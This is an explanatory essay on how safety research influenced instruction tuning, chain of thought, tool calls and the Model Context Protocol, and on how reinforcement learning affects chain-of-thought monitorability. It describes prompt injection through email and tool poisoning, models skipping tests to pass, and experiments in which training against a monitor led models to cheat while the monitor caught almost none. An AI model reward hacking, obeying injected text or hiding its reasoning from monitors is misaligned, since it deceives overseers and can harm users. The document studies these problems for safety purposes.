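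Safety researchers had asked for preference training, developed it and brought it into a product, but it spread because users liked the result. OpenAI used it for ChatGPT, released in November 2022. In a 2023 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Leike called it "the popular method today". Leike also doubted that it would work for systems much more capable than people, because it trains a model to avoid only the mistakes that people would find. Kumar and Garrabrant had raised a similar worry about systems that model their judges.

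Companies would very probably have produced models that follow instructions without the safety researchers' work. Google's FLAN and a similar model called T0 learned from large collections of standard language tasks with instructions attached, and groups outside the safety field had already used human feedback to improve dialogue and translation systems. But training on the T0 and FLAN data gave worse results on prompts written by OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 on each dataset and compared both versions and InstructGPT with a common baseline. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the baseline 73% of the time, the T0 version 27% and the FLAN version 30%. OpenAI's researchers ran this comparison on their own customers' prompts, which favours their method. Even so, it suggests that the safety researchers made plain-language instruction work better and arrive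 sooner.

### Written reasoning for the sake of accuracy

Chain-of-thought prompting came from a Google team that, in January 2022, was trying to raise language models' scores on multi-step problems. Those scores had improved little as models grew. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight solved problems before the question they wanted answered. In one, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The standard prompt gave only the answer, 11, while the new one also explained that two cans of three make six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then received a question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It answered 27 after the standard examples, but after the longer ones it worked through the steps and correctly answered 9.

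The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. The GPT-3 model here is a later version that Wei and colleagues presumed to be an InstructGPT model.

| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
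| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6 | 0.4 |

PaLM's 56.9% slightly exceeded the previous record of 55%, which had required a version of GPT-3 trained specially for the task. The method made the smaller LaMDA models worse because they wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense, so someone who tried it on a small model would probably have given it up.

Wei and colleagues also tested why the method worked, using the largest LaMDA. When the model wrote only an equation before its answer, it got 5.4% right, slightly less than with no working at all. When it wrote a row of dots, which gave it the same extra computation without any content, it got 6.4%. When it gave its reasoning after its answer, it got 6.1%. The model did better only when it wrote out the steps in words before answering.

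These checks matter to anyone who hopes to learn from a model's reasoning, because they suggest that the answer depended on the text. On these problems, English worked where equations and dots did not. The researchers also read 50 of LaMDA's chains of thought that led to correct answers, and the reasoning was sound in all but one or two. They warned that this was partly because the right number is hard to guess. On multiple-choice questions, the model was much more likely to reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

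The Google team mentioned the benefit for readers but did not emphasise it. They listed an "interpretable window" into the model's behaviour as one of the method's advantages, and cautioned that nobody could yet fully describe the computation behind an answer. In a later comparison with research on explanations, they wrote that their goal was to break hard problems into steps and that "interpretability is just a side effect".

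MIRI had asked for the same thing about two months earlier, so chain of thought passes the test of a dated and recognisable request. It's also the clearest case of a property industry would have adopted anyway. Researchers at DeepMind had trained a model to write out solutions to maths problems in 2017, OpenAI did something similar in 2021 with GSM8K itself, and another Google group used written intermediate steps to predict what programs would output. Within months, others found that a large model would write out its reasoning without any examples if the prompt ended "Let's think step by step", as *Dive into Deep Learning* notes. Wei and colleagues had also identified the expense of producing a large set of good written reasoning, the obstacle that defeated the Visible Thoughts Project. Their method needed only eight examples, which cost almost nothing to produce, because the model had already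 learned the rest in pretraining.

### Safety researchers take stock

By the summer of 2022, safety researchers could assume that models would write out their reasoning, and could ask how to use it. In August, Tamera Lanham proposed a line of research on LessWrong called externalized reasoning oversight. A developer would get a model to do as much of its thinking as possible in natural language, and an overseer would read the reasoning and reject outputs if it showed signs of deception or other bad intent. This works only if the answer depends on the written reasoning and the text contains no hidden messages. Wei and colleagues' experiment, in which the model gave its reasoning after the answer, bears on the first condition, but only for maths problems, where the model had no reason to hide anything.

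Leike described a broader change of view in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a December 2022 essay excerpted in Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism*. A few years earlier, the most likely route to very capable AI had seemed to be reinforcement learning from scratch in games and simulated worlds with many agents. Such a system would learn to survive and win but know little about what people value, so its developers would have had to teach it human values as well as make it act on them. Language models learned a good deal about human values from their training text. Leike counted this among the developments that had made AI "more favorable to alignment" than it first looked. He attributed the improvement to how the technology had turned out, and did not claim that safety researchers had steered companies away from game-playing agents.

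In the replies to *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach*, one reader agreed that the shift seemed good but asked how far it went. The reader argued that if pretraining taught all human values, fine-tuning with human feedback would be unnecessary, and asked how anyone could tell which values were missing. Another suggested that perhaps none were. In this view, a pretrained model can play many characters and switches between them haphazardly, and human feedback might select a few and keep the model to them. Marks and colleagues later gave a similar account of Claude.

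Karnofsky, whose 2012 essay had recommended tools over agents, was more guarded in *Success without dignity* (2023), which considers how the world might avoid disaster from AI partly by luck. He thought danger was "likely by default - but not assured" if developers pretrained a model on text and then applied reinforcement learning with human judges. InstructGPT was an early model trained this way, and its reinforcement learning used only a small fraction of the computation that pretraining did.

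In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike looked back at the optimism of 2022 and wrote that reinforcement learning had since become "a much bigger deal".

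## Models that act through tool calls, 2021 to 2026

InstructGPT could follow instructions, but it could only write text. It could not look anything up, and it had no information about events after its training text ended. Between 2021 and 2024, researchers at OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic connected language models to other software, mainly to make the models more useful. Two of the early papers also listed oversight as a benefit.

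### A text browser for GPT-3

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) described a version of GPT-3 that answered questions using a text-based web browser. At each step the model received a written summary of the question, the visible part of the page and a few other details, and replied with one command from a short fixed list. It could search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, go back, quote a passage or stop. The software ignored any other output. When the browsing ended, the model wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted.

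GPT-3 had never seen these commands, so it learned them by imitating about 6,000 demonstrations in which people answered questions with the same browser. People also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and most of these comparisons were used to train a reward model. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on a Reddit forum 69% of the time.

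The OpenAI team used a search engine for a practical reason, since Bing already worked well and covered recent documents. Their reason for the quotations was closer to safety research. A judge can't easily tell whether an answer on an unfamiliar subject is true, but can tell whether a quoted passage supports it. Nakano and colleagues also pointed out that people could inspect the whole browsing process, which made WebGPT easier to understand than GPT-3. They recognized that because training rewarded the model for references that judges found convincing, it might learn to pick one-sided evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant had feared something similar from systems that model their judges.

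Nakano and colleagues also considered the risks of live web access. A model that could fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a respectable source for its own answer, and reinforcement learning would strengthen this behavior if the model discovered it. WebGPT couldn't do this because, on the web, it could only send searches and follow existing links. The researchers thought developers should have to meet a higher standard of proof before giving more capable models web access, even during training.

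Of the steps towards tool calls, WebGPT owes the most to safety researchers. The acknowledgements in Nakano and colleagues' WebGPT paper credit Christiano and Beth Barnes, who both worked on AI safety, with suggesting the project. But other groups were already working on similar ideas. The paper cites a 2021 system that learned to issue a series of search queries, and earlier programs that learned to operate web browsers.

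### Reasoning between actions

WebGPT chose its commands without writing down why. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined actions with chain of thought. Yao, then an intern at Google, and colleagues gave Google's PaLM model one to six worked examples in which written thoughts alternated with actions. To answer questions using Wikipedia, the model could search for an article, look up a phrase in it, or finish with an answer.

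An ordinary agent chooses each action from a set A. ReAct enlarges the choice to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible texts. A thought from L doesn't change the outside world but becomes part of the context, so c(t+1) = (c(t), thought), and the model chooses its next step based on this updated context. The table shows PaLM's success rate, in percent, with reasoning alone, actions alone, and both.

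| Test | Reasoning | Actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that draw on several articles) | 29.4 | 25.7 | 27.4 |
| FEVER (checking claims against Wikipedia) | 56.3 | 58.9 | 60.9 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game) | not tested | 45 | 71 |
| WebShop (finding a product that fits a request) | not tested | 30.1 | 40.0 |

Reasoning alone did slightly better than ReAct on HotpotQA, and the researchers read 200 attempts to find out why. Invented facts or thoughts caused 56% of the failures with reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. Bad reasoning caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for reasoning alone. One common error was repeating the same thoughts and actions in a loop. Looking things up kept the model to the facts but made its reasoning less flexible. Switching between the two methods gave the best scores on both Wikipedia tests.

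Yao and colleagues wrote mostly about ReAct's performance. The last of the four advantages they listed was that it was "human aligned and controllable". People could see which facts came from Wikipedia and which from the model, and could correct an agent in the middle of a task by editing one of its thoughts. MIRI had wanted people to be able to do the same with its AI dungeon master. Yao and colleagues also warned that a model connected to the outside world might look up private information or do harm, and they chose test environments where it couldn't, such as WebShop, where the model could not make real purchases.

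It is less clear that the written thoughts caused the improvement. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the prompts and found that neither the alternation of thoughts and actions nor the content of the thoughts explained the results. Performance depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the task, and even using synonyms in the examples affected it. These findings don't invalidate ReAct's scores, but an overseer who reads a sensible thought before an action can't assume that the thought produced it.

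### Tools as a product feature

Large models made arithmetic mistakes that a calculator would not, and their facts went out of date. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) tried to fix these weaknesses in *Toolformer*, a paper mostly from Meta, by having a model teach itself to use tools. Earlier approaches had required either a lot of human labelling or a separate method for each task.

They started with GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and gave it a few examples of each tool. It then inserted possible calls into a large body of ordinary text, and software ran them. A call was worth keeping if its result helped the model predict the words that followed. Let L⁺ be the cross-entropy loss on those words when the model sees the call and its result. Let L⁻ be the loss without the call, or with the call but no result, whichever is lower. The software kept a call only if

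L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold. Suppose the loss is 2.1 without the call, 1.9 with the call alone and 0.7 with the result (invented figures). Then L⁻ is 1.9, the gain is 1.2, and the call passes a threshold of 1. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the surviving calls in it.

When Toolformer writes "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or", it can add a request for a calculator to divide 400 by 1400. The software pauses the model, runs the calculator, inserts 0.29, and lets the model continue with "29%". On three tests of completing factual statements, Toolformer beat the best other model of its size by 5 to 19 percentage points, and it also beat GPT-3, which was about 26 times larger.

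Schick and colleagues gave cost and generality as the reasons for their method. They noted that people and models may find different things useful, and they used prediction loss to choose which tool calls to keep, without anyone judging whether the calls made sense to a person. The calls were still readable, because every tool had to take and return text to fit into a language model's output.

Four months later, OpenAI built the same ability into the models it sold to programmers. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) presented it as a more reliable way to connect GPT models to outside software. A programmer describes the available functions in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the data a program accepts. OpenAI had fine-tuned the models to detect when a function was needed and to write a request that matched its description. For example, "Email Anya to see if she wants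 to get coffee next Friday" becomes a call to a function named send_email, with a recipient and a body. In *OpenAI*, a blog entry about the release, the software developer Simon Willison called this effectively an implementation of ReAct, a method from a research paper published eight months earlier.

### One protocol for many tools

Function calling standardised how models requested a tool but not how applications connected to it, so each company that wanted its AI assistant to read Google Drive, for example, had to write its own connection. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, from November 2024, gave this duplication as the reason for a common standard. Linking ten applications separately to a hundred data sources takes 1,000 connections, but with a shared protocol each application and each source needs only one, for a total of 110. The stated aim was to help models "produce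 better, more relevant responses", and the announcement contained no argument about oversight.

Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, later said that the protocol began as an internal project to solve a problem its own teams had. In December 2025, Anthropic gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. The Agentic AI Foundation's leading members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. By then there were more than 10,000 published servers (programs that offer tools through the protocol), and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it. In *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*, Soria Parra (2025), one of the protocol's two creators, counted over 97 million monthly downloads of its programming kits.

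Companies that compete with Anthropic and differ widely in their attitude to safety adopted the same arrangement within a year, which suggests they would have adopted something like it without any safety argument. The foundation did list "security controls" among the arrangement's benefits, along with simple integration and faster deployment. Businesses don't want an AI system to leak their customer records or delete their files, so they were willing to pay for part of what safety researchers wanted from tool calls.

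### What an overseer can do with a tool call

The software that carries out a tool call can record or refuse it, as in the weather example. It can also apply standing permissions, such as letting an agent read a calendar but not change it. An owner can put all these checks in a separate program between the agent and its tools.

Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It compares this gateway to a network firewall. The gateway checks every tool call and response against the owner's policy, limits how fast the agent can make requests, and keeps a record that nobody can alter afterwards. This works even if the agent's developer doesn't understand how the model reached its decision. Drexler had relied on the same idea when he proposed controlling AI services at the boundaries between them.

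Human approval has remained optional in the Model Context Protocol. The first version only recommended it, and so did a text in circulation in July 2026. IntuitionLabs' *MCP Server Permissions Architecture* (2026), a consultancy's guide, adds that authorization (checking who may connect to a server and what they may do) is also optional. A feature called roots told a server which folders to work in but didn't stop it from opening others, and the protocol's maintainers have since marked it for removal.

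A log shows which request the model made but not the reason for it. Permissions are also loose for broad tools. One of OpenAI's examples from June 2023, sql_query, lets the model send any command the database account allows.

### Instructions and data in one channel

OpenAI's announcement also described the main security problem, now usually called prompt injection. Someone had already demonstrated that text in a tool's output could instruct a model to do things its user hadn't asked for.

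Tool calls were easy to add because a model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the results of its tools as a single sequence of tokens. The same design can lead it to obey hostile text in a tool result. Database software can accept a command and a customer's name separately, so a name that looks like a command is still treated as a name. A language model has no such separation, so developers mark where each part begins and train the model to respect the marks. This makes the model less likely to obey hostile text but does not rule it out.

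Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message asks the assistant to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. The tool that reads the mailbox returns this request along with everything else. If the model follows it, it writes an ordinary call to send_email. The log records a valid call by an authorised agent but doesn't show that a stranger chose the recipient.

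OpenAI advised programmers to use information only from trusted tools, and to have the user confirm before an assistant sends an email, posts online or makes a purchase. But an assistant that reads the web can't use only trusted text, and people who must approve every step lose much of the time the assistant was supposed to save, as Gwern had argued about human checks in general. Permissions are more dependable, since a rule against sending email to unknown addresses works even when the model has been fooled, but the owner has to think of the rule in advance.

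A common protocol makes the problem larger because users can now connect tools written by strangers. The Model Context Protocol's specification warns that the protocol works through "arbitrary data access and code execution paths". IntuitionLabs lists "tool poisoning" among the known weaknesses. In this attack, hostile instructions are placed in the tool's description, which the model reads before it makes any call.

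Industry groups work on controlling agents' tool calls as a matter of computer security. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026), written in collaboration with Anthropic, recommends practices for safe deployment and changes to the protocol. It explicitly excludes model safety and alignment except where they affect security. Defences against outsiders who hijack an agent also help when an agent misbehaves by itself, because a gateway refuses a forbidden call whatever the cause. Security has therefore given companies a commercial reason to adopt some of the controls that safety researchers wanted.

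### The dispute of 2023

In the spring of 2023, programs such as AutoGPT drew a lot of attention. They called a language model repeatedly to pursue a goal the user had typed in. They rarely worked well, but they forced safety researchers to ask whether such agents were a good development.

Paul Christiano thought that language-model agents were a relatively safe way to build capable AI. He then ran the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and wanted its testers to publish what they learned about the agents' abilities. Most worries about AI takeover, he said, came from training an opaque system end to end to maximise some measure of success. AutoGPT instead took steps that a person would have rated highly as ways to reach the goal, so the model's picture of acceptable human behaviour influenced each one. He argued that improving the software around the model would also let a weaker model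 reach a given level of ability, and he considered weaker models less likely to deceive their trainers. When people design the connections between an agent's parts, they can also see what it is doing and intervene at more points.

This argument was about agents at a fixed level of ability. Christiano was ambivalent about making agents better sooner. He strongly discouraged anyone from doing it for the sake of safety, because commercial researchers were already looking for the same improvements and an extra safety researcher would add little. As evidence, he noted that several people had independently discovered chain of thought within two months of GPT-3's release.

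The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reached a similar conclusion in an essay the same year through folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people's actions by their beliefs and desires. They described agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent had a file of its observations, goals and plans, written in English, and a program fed the relevant sentences to a language model to decide what the agent did next. One resident, Sam Moore, set out to run in a local election and spent the day asking neighbours for their votes, and anyone could find out why by reading his file.

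They argued that language agents avoid a known difficulty in specifying rewards. Researchers once tried to train a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, and the robot learned to turn the brick upside down. A language agent needs no reward formula, because the user can tell it in English to put the red brick on the blue one, and its language model won't treat flipping the brick as success.

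Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini put numbers on the benefit by borrowing an estimate from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. It concerns a world that has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini summarise the relevant part as four propositions:

1. It is much harder to build AGI that is unlikely to seek power than to build AGI of similar ability that isn't safe in this way.
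2. Some AGI systems will meet inputs that lead them to seek power.
3. Their power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers humanity.
4. That would be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave these claims probabilities of 0.4, 0.65, 0.4 and 0.95, each assuming the earlier claims hold. The product is about 0.1. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought language agents reduced the first and third probabilities "very substantially" and the second moderately. If that means dividing the first and third by ten and halving the second, the product is 0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95, or about 0.05%. If it means halving the first and third and cutting the second by a quarter, the product is 0.2 × 0.49 × 0.2 × 0.95, or about 1.9%. Because their wording fits both results, the figures are better read as an illustration than as a measurement.

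Their estimate also depended on companies deploying language agents widely. They expected this because such agents were more capable than the alternatives and easier to use, customers prefer systems they can understand, and the safety benefits would attract investment. But they warned that language agents might struggle with skills that take practice, and that investment would shift to reinforcement learning if it did better at those skills.

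They argued that the model inside an agent would have no reason to mislead anyone, because nobody tells it that its answers control an agent's actions. That assumption soon became outdated, because function calling gives the model a list of the actions it can take. A reader of the essay also pointed out that people draw on many beliefs they never write down, and questioned how much of a good planner's knowledge would fit in a text file.

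Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied to Christiano that companies would not build the safe kind of agent. He said that splitting a task among several calls to a model almost never beat a single well-written prompt, and that AutoGPT did not work. He expected developers to train models end to end on complicated, game-like tasks until they could plan over long periods. The results would still be language-model agents, but most of the planning would happen inside the model. He considered this one of the worst ways for AI to develop, because such agents would be so hard to align.

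Another reader offered Voyager as a counterexample. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, used a language model to write small programs, and its designers had shown that removing parts of the surrounding system made it play worse. Habryka accepted the example but suspected that a company like OpenAI would solve the same problem mostly with reinforcement learning and keep only a thin layer of software around the model. The table lists the two men's predictions.

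| Question | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and written reasoning | Their advantage over immediate answers will keep growing | No strong view on tools; models will use them much as people do |
| Splitting tasks among separate calls | 50% chance that it helps about as much as chain of thought | Little evidence that it helps |
| End-to-end reinforcement learning | At most a marginal gain, probably smaller than from human feedback | A big difference to performance |
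| Readability after such training | Models will still use steps and interfaces that people can follow, at least superficially | Written reasoning will become less faithful, and code less readable |

Christiano was right about tools, as the spread of the Model Context Protocol shows. Habryka was right about reinforcement learning, which by 2026 Leike was calling a much bigger deal than it had been in 2022. Christiano had also thought that agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared, but by 2025 researchers had caught models writing "Let's hack" before cheating on a task. Christiano and Habryka's disagreement about readability mattered most for safety. Who was right about the readability of a model's actions, as opposed to its reasoning, depends on what companies have done to the tool call since.

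### How separate the parts still are

The most important change is in the training. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it had used reinforcement learning to teach its o3 model to use tools and to judge when to use them. WebGPT had tried reinforcement learning on a browsing model four years earlier, but it rewarded answers that people would prefer, and the gain was small. When the reward depends on the result of a long task, training strengthens whatever sequence of calls led to a good result. A gateway can still log and refuse each call. But Christiano's reason for trusting each step was that the model chose it because a person would have approved, and that no longer holds.

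*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a LessWrong post from late 2024, separates the question of whether a system consists of readable parts, such as written reasoning and calls to a search engine, from the question of how developers trained the model inside it. On this view, a system of readable parts is fairly safe if the model only learned to predict text, and much less safe if it learned to solve hard problems by any means that worked. A critic in the replies preferred a weak model with a lot of reinforcement learning and visible reasoning to a strong model that does everything internally. The author objected to comparing them at equal ability, arguing that reinforcement learning pushes ability to dangerous levels. The author had earlier hoped that companies would improve the software around their models rather than the models themselves, and admitted that this had perhaps been too optimistic.

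Bundling tool calls into a script can also make an agent harder to oversee. When Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, joined the Agentic AI Foundation, one of the new ideas it mentioned was "Code Mode", in which the model writes a program that calls the tools. To check 200 customer accounts, an agent would otherwise make 200 requests and read 200 replies. With Code Mode it makes one request and the replies go to the script, which is faster and cheaper. But an overseer who sees only the model's output has to judge the whole program at once, even if it is long, and the model writes no notes between the calls. If the gateway sits between the script and the tools, it can still log or refuse each of the 200 calls, so the loss of oversight depends on where the owner puts the checks. Bundling also improves security in one way, because hostile text in a customer's record can't steer a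 model that never reads it.

Letting a model control a whole computer screen weakens permissions further. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could look at screenshots, move the mouse and type. The model still makes separate requests, but a request may now be just a click at a certain point on the screen. The same click might open a menu, delete a file or buy a plane ticket, so an owner can't permit the harmless ones by name. This approach gives up the short list of commands with known effects that WebGPT had, so that the model can use software that has no interface for programs. The log is useful only alongside the screenshots. The owner can still limit which accounts and websites the computer can reach, but that is a much coarser control than a list of functions.

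Agents now also call on other agents. In April 2025 Google published a protocol that lets agents from different companies pass tasks to each other. A server on the Model Context Protocol can also request work from a user's model, which the specification calls "recursive LLM interactions". This is close to what Christiano had in mind when he gave even odds that splitting work among separate calls would prove very useful. It resembles Ought's factored cognition, with models in place of people, and it can make a system more modular. For example, a lead agent can give one assistant access to the web and another access to private files, so that no single assistant can both read a secret and publish it.

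Agents send each other messages in ordinary language, which people can read, but there may be far more messages than anyone will read. Each message is also outside text that can carry hostile instructions, and an agent without permission to do something may ask one that has it. A log of individual calls shows the second agent making a permitted request. To trace that request to its source, an overseer has to combine the records of both agents, which may belong to different companies.

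## What reinforcement learning does to written reasoning, 2024 to 2026

Oliver Habryka predicted in 2023 that heavy reinforcement learning would make models' written reasoning less faithful to what they do. Researchers could test this once OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. Earlier models wrote out their reasoning when prompted. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before it answered and rewarded it for the result, and DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic soon released their own reasoning models. The rewards made models much better at mathematics and programming. Experiments on how they affect the written reasoning have had mixed results.

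### Why the reward leaves the wording free

In a common form of this training, the model makes several attempts at the same problem and a program scores each final answer. If attempt i earns the reward Rᵢ and the group's average reward is R̄, the attempt's advantage is Aᵢ = Rᵢ − R̄. The training software then changes the model's weights in the direction

Aᵢ × Σ ∇ ln π(zₜ).

The sum runs over every token zₜ in the attempt, in both the chain of thought and the answer, and every token gets the same multiplier. For each token, π(zₜ) is the probability the model gave it, and ∇ ln π(zₜ) is the change in the weights that would raise that probability fastest.

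Suppose a model makes four attempts to repair a program, and two of them pass the tests. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the advantages are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. In one of the passing attempts, the model repaired the program. In the other, it wrote that the task looked hard and that it would skip some of the tests, then skipped them. Training makes both attempts more likely, so it reinforces the written admission along with the cheating. It would have reinforced a vague or misleading explanation just as much, because the reward depends only on the test results.

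A model trained this way gains nothing directly by hiding its intentions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares the chain of thought to a person's private thoughts, which nobody punishes. But nothing in the formula keeps the text readable or complete. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) attributes the text's readability to pretraining, as Korbak and colleagues do. Pretraining also links the text to the model's actions, because after a model writes that it will skip the tests, skipping them is the more likely continuation.

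Several things could weaken this inheritance. Developers can save money by penalising long reasoning, but the penalty encourages models to compress it. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training aimed at the answer can also change the reasoning. The wording might also drift at random over a long training run.

### A score for monitorability

In December 2025 Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, proposed a score that later studies have adopted, called g-mean squared:

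g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The true positive rate is the share of misbehaving attempts that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of well-behaved attempts that it does not flag. Suppose a model makes 200 attempts and cheats in 40 of them. The monitor flags 32 of those 40, so its true positive rate is 0.8. It also wrongly flags 16 of the 160 honest attempts, so its true negative rate is 0.9. The score is the product of the two rates, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flipped a coin would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A monitor that never flagged anything would classify 80% of the attempts correctly but score 0.

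The score must allow for cheating rates that differ between models and change as a model is trained. Many standard measures change with the rate of cheating even when the monitor is equally good. Suppose a monitor correctly classifies 99% of cheating attempts and 99% of honest ones. If half the attempts are cheating, its F1 score, a common summary of accuracy, is 0.99. If one in a hundred is cheating, there are as many false alarms as correct ones, and F1 falls to 0.66. G-mean² is 0.98 in both cases.

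The score depends on the monitor as well as the model. Guan and colleagues point out that a complete and honest chain of thought in French would score badly with a monitor that couldn't read French. They also require only that a monitor can use the text to predict the behaviour in question, not that the text reflects everything that happens inside the model.

### Rewards on the reasoning itself

Baker and colleagues first measured how much reading a model's chain of thought helps a monitor catch cheating. They had GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, monitor a more capable reasoning model while OpenAI trained it on programming tasks. The reasoning model had found two shortcuts that passed the tests in nearly every task without doing the work, and both left traces that a simple text search could find afterwards. The monitor caught 60% of these cases when it saw only the model's actions and outputs,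 and 95% when it also read the chain of thought, with a similar share of false alarms. This is unusually good evidence because it comes from one of OpenAI's real training runs. However, the shortcuts were so widespread that people would soon have noticed them too, and the researchers spotted one of them at the same time as the monitor.

Baker and colleagues then tested penalising the model whenever the monitor objected, using a smaller model on the same kind of task, with tests it could tamper with. When they rewarded the model only for passing the tests, it cheated more and more often, but by halfway through training a monitor reading only its reasoning caught almost every case. They then trained a second copy whose reward also depended on the monitor not flagging it. This copy solved more tasks honestly and cheated less, but it still cheated at a fairly high rate, and the share of its cheating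 that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero.

The monitor in this experiment could not see the model's actions, which would have revealed much of the cheating, but the result still shows that training against a monitor can make it stop detecting cheating. To look for a safe amount of such training, Baker and colleagues used the monitor as a filter, sampling up to 32 solutions to each problem and accepting the first that the monitor passed. Early on, the copy trained against the monitor gave better results. About a quarter of the way through training, its rate of accepted cheating began to climb, while the other copy's stayed low. A developer who knew the true rate of cheating could stop at the right moment, but nobody knows that rate outside an experiment.

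Baker and colleagues therefore recommended leaving the chain of thought alone and accepting the loss in performance, which they called a "monitorability tax". This is a form of alignment tax, and companies have an incentive to avoid it, since training against the monitor improved the model at first. OpenAI nevertheless made it a policy not to grade the reasoning of its reasoning models directly. Unlike adopting written reasoning, this safety measure gives up measurable performance. Commercial interest does help in one way, because showing users a summary instead of the original reasoning makes the model harder for competitors to copy and removes the need to make the original presentable.

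### Grading by accident

The policy turned out to be hard to keep. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (Carroll, Korbak et al., May 2026) disclosed that a new automated check at OpenAI had found rewards that depended on the chain of thought. This affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.3 mini, and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, but not GPT-5.5. The researchers found no clear loss of monitorability, though they could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

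Anthropic reported a similar problem, in which a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The same error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and it went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had affected a much smaller number of attempts by Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of its training, and a miscommunication had exposed the reasoning of Opus 4. Redwood Research, a group that works on keeping untrustworthy AI under control, collected these incidents in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* and argued that Anthropic should have changed its processes after the earlier Opus 4.6 error.

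The 8% is the share of chains of thought that the reward function could see. It doesn't measure how often a chain of thought lost reward because of its content, so the pressure may have been far weaker than in Baker and colleagues' experiment, where the monitor judged every attempt. Still, two companies that wanted to keep reasoning out of the reward failed to do so across several released models. OpenAI showed its analysis to Redwood before publishing it, and *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* credits OpenAI with changing the text to address Redwood's most important criticisms.

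Guan and colleagues had earlier trained models to obscure their reasoning, to see whether their tests would detect it. One run rewarded any chain of thought that made later actions hard to predict. Monitorability fell sharply, and most of the fall came with a large drop in how much the model wrote. A second run penalised only the mention of three topics, and monitorability fell slightly in one of 13 evaluations. Narrow accidental pressure may therefore do limited damage, but the researchers ran each version only once and suspected that the three topics seldom came up in the training tasks.

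### Wrong rewards on the answer alone

In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) tested what happens when a developer keeps the chain of thought out of the reward but rewards the wrong answers. They took three open-weight models with 20 billion to 120 billion parameters and trained two versions of each on every task. The control version received a reward that matched the instructions, and the other received a reward that favoured something else. Neither reward depended on the reasoning. The table shows averages over the three models. The hack rate is the share of answers that served the faulty reward instead of the instructions.

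| Task | What the reward favoured | Hack rate, control | Hack rate, faulty reward | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Answers over the limit | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Score two answers that people liked equally | Preferring the one from Google's Gemini | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Write a program that passes every test | Passing some tests but not all | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
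| Average | | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

On average, the monitor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, flagged 18% of the hacks. The average score of 0.13 was worse than a coin toss because the monitor almost always classified the model as following its instructions.

The scores in the table include Guan and colleagues' correction for cases where researchers cause the misbehaviour themselves. On the programming task, the control version of the smallest model hacked 15% of the time, and the version with the faulty reward hacked 67% of the time. The faulty reward must therefore account for at least (0.67 − 0.15)/0.67, or 78%, of the second version's hacks. A monitor that flags 78% of that version's hacks is given a true positive rate of 100%, and one that flags 39% is given 50%.

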